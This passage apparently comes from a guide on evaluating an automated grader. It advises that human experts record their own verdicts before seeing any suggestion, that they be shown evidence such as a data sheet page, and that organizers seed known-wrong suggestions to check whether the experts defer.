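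Experts should therefore record their own verdict before they see any suggestion, just as they should before a discussion. They will probably defer less if they are shown evidence, such as the relevant page of a data sheet, than if they are shown a ready-made verdict. It also helps to include a few suggestions that the organizer knows are wrong. If experts accept most of these, their assisted verdicts are not a sound basis for correcting the grader.
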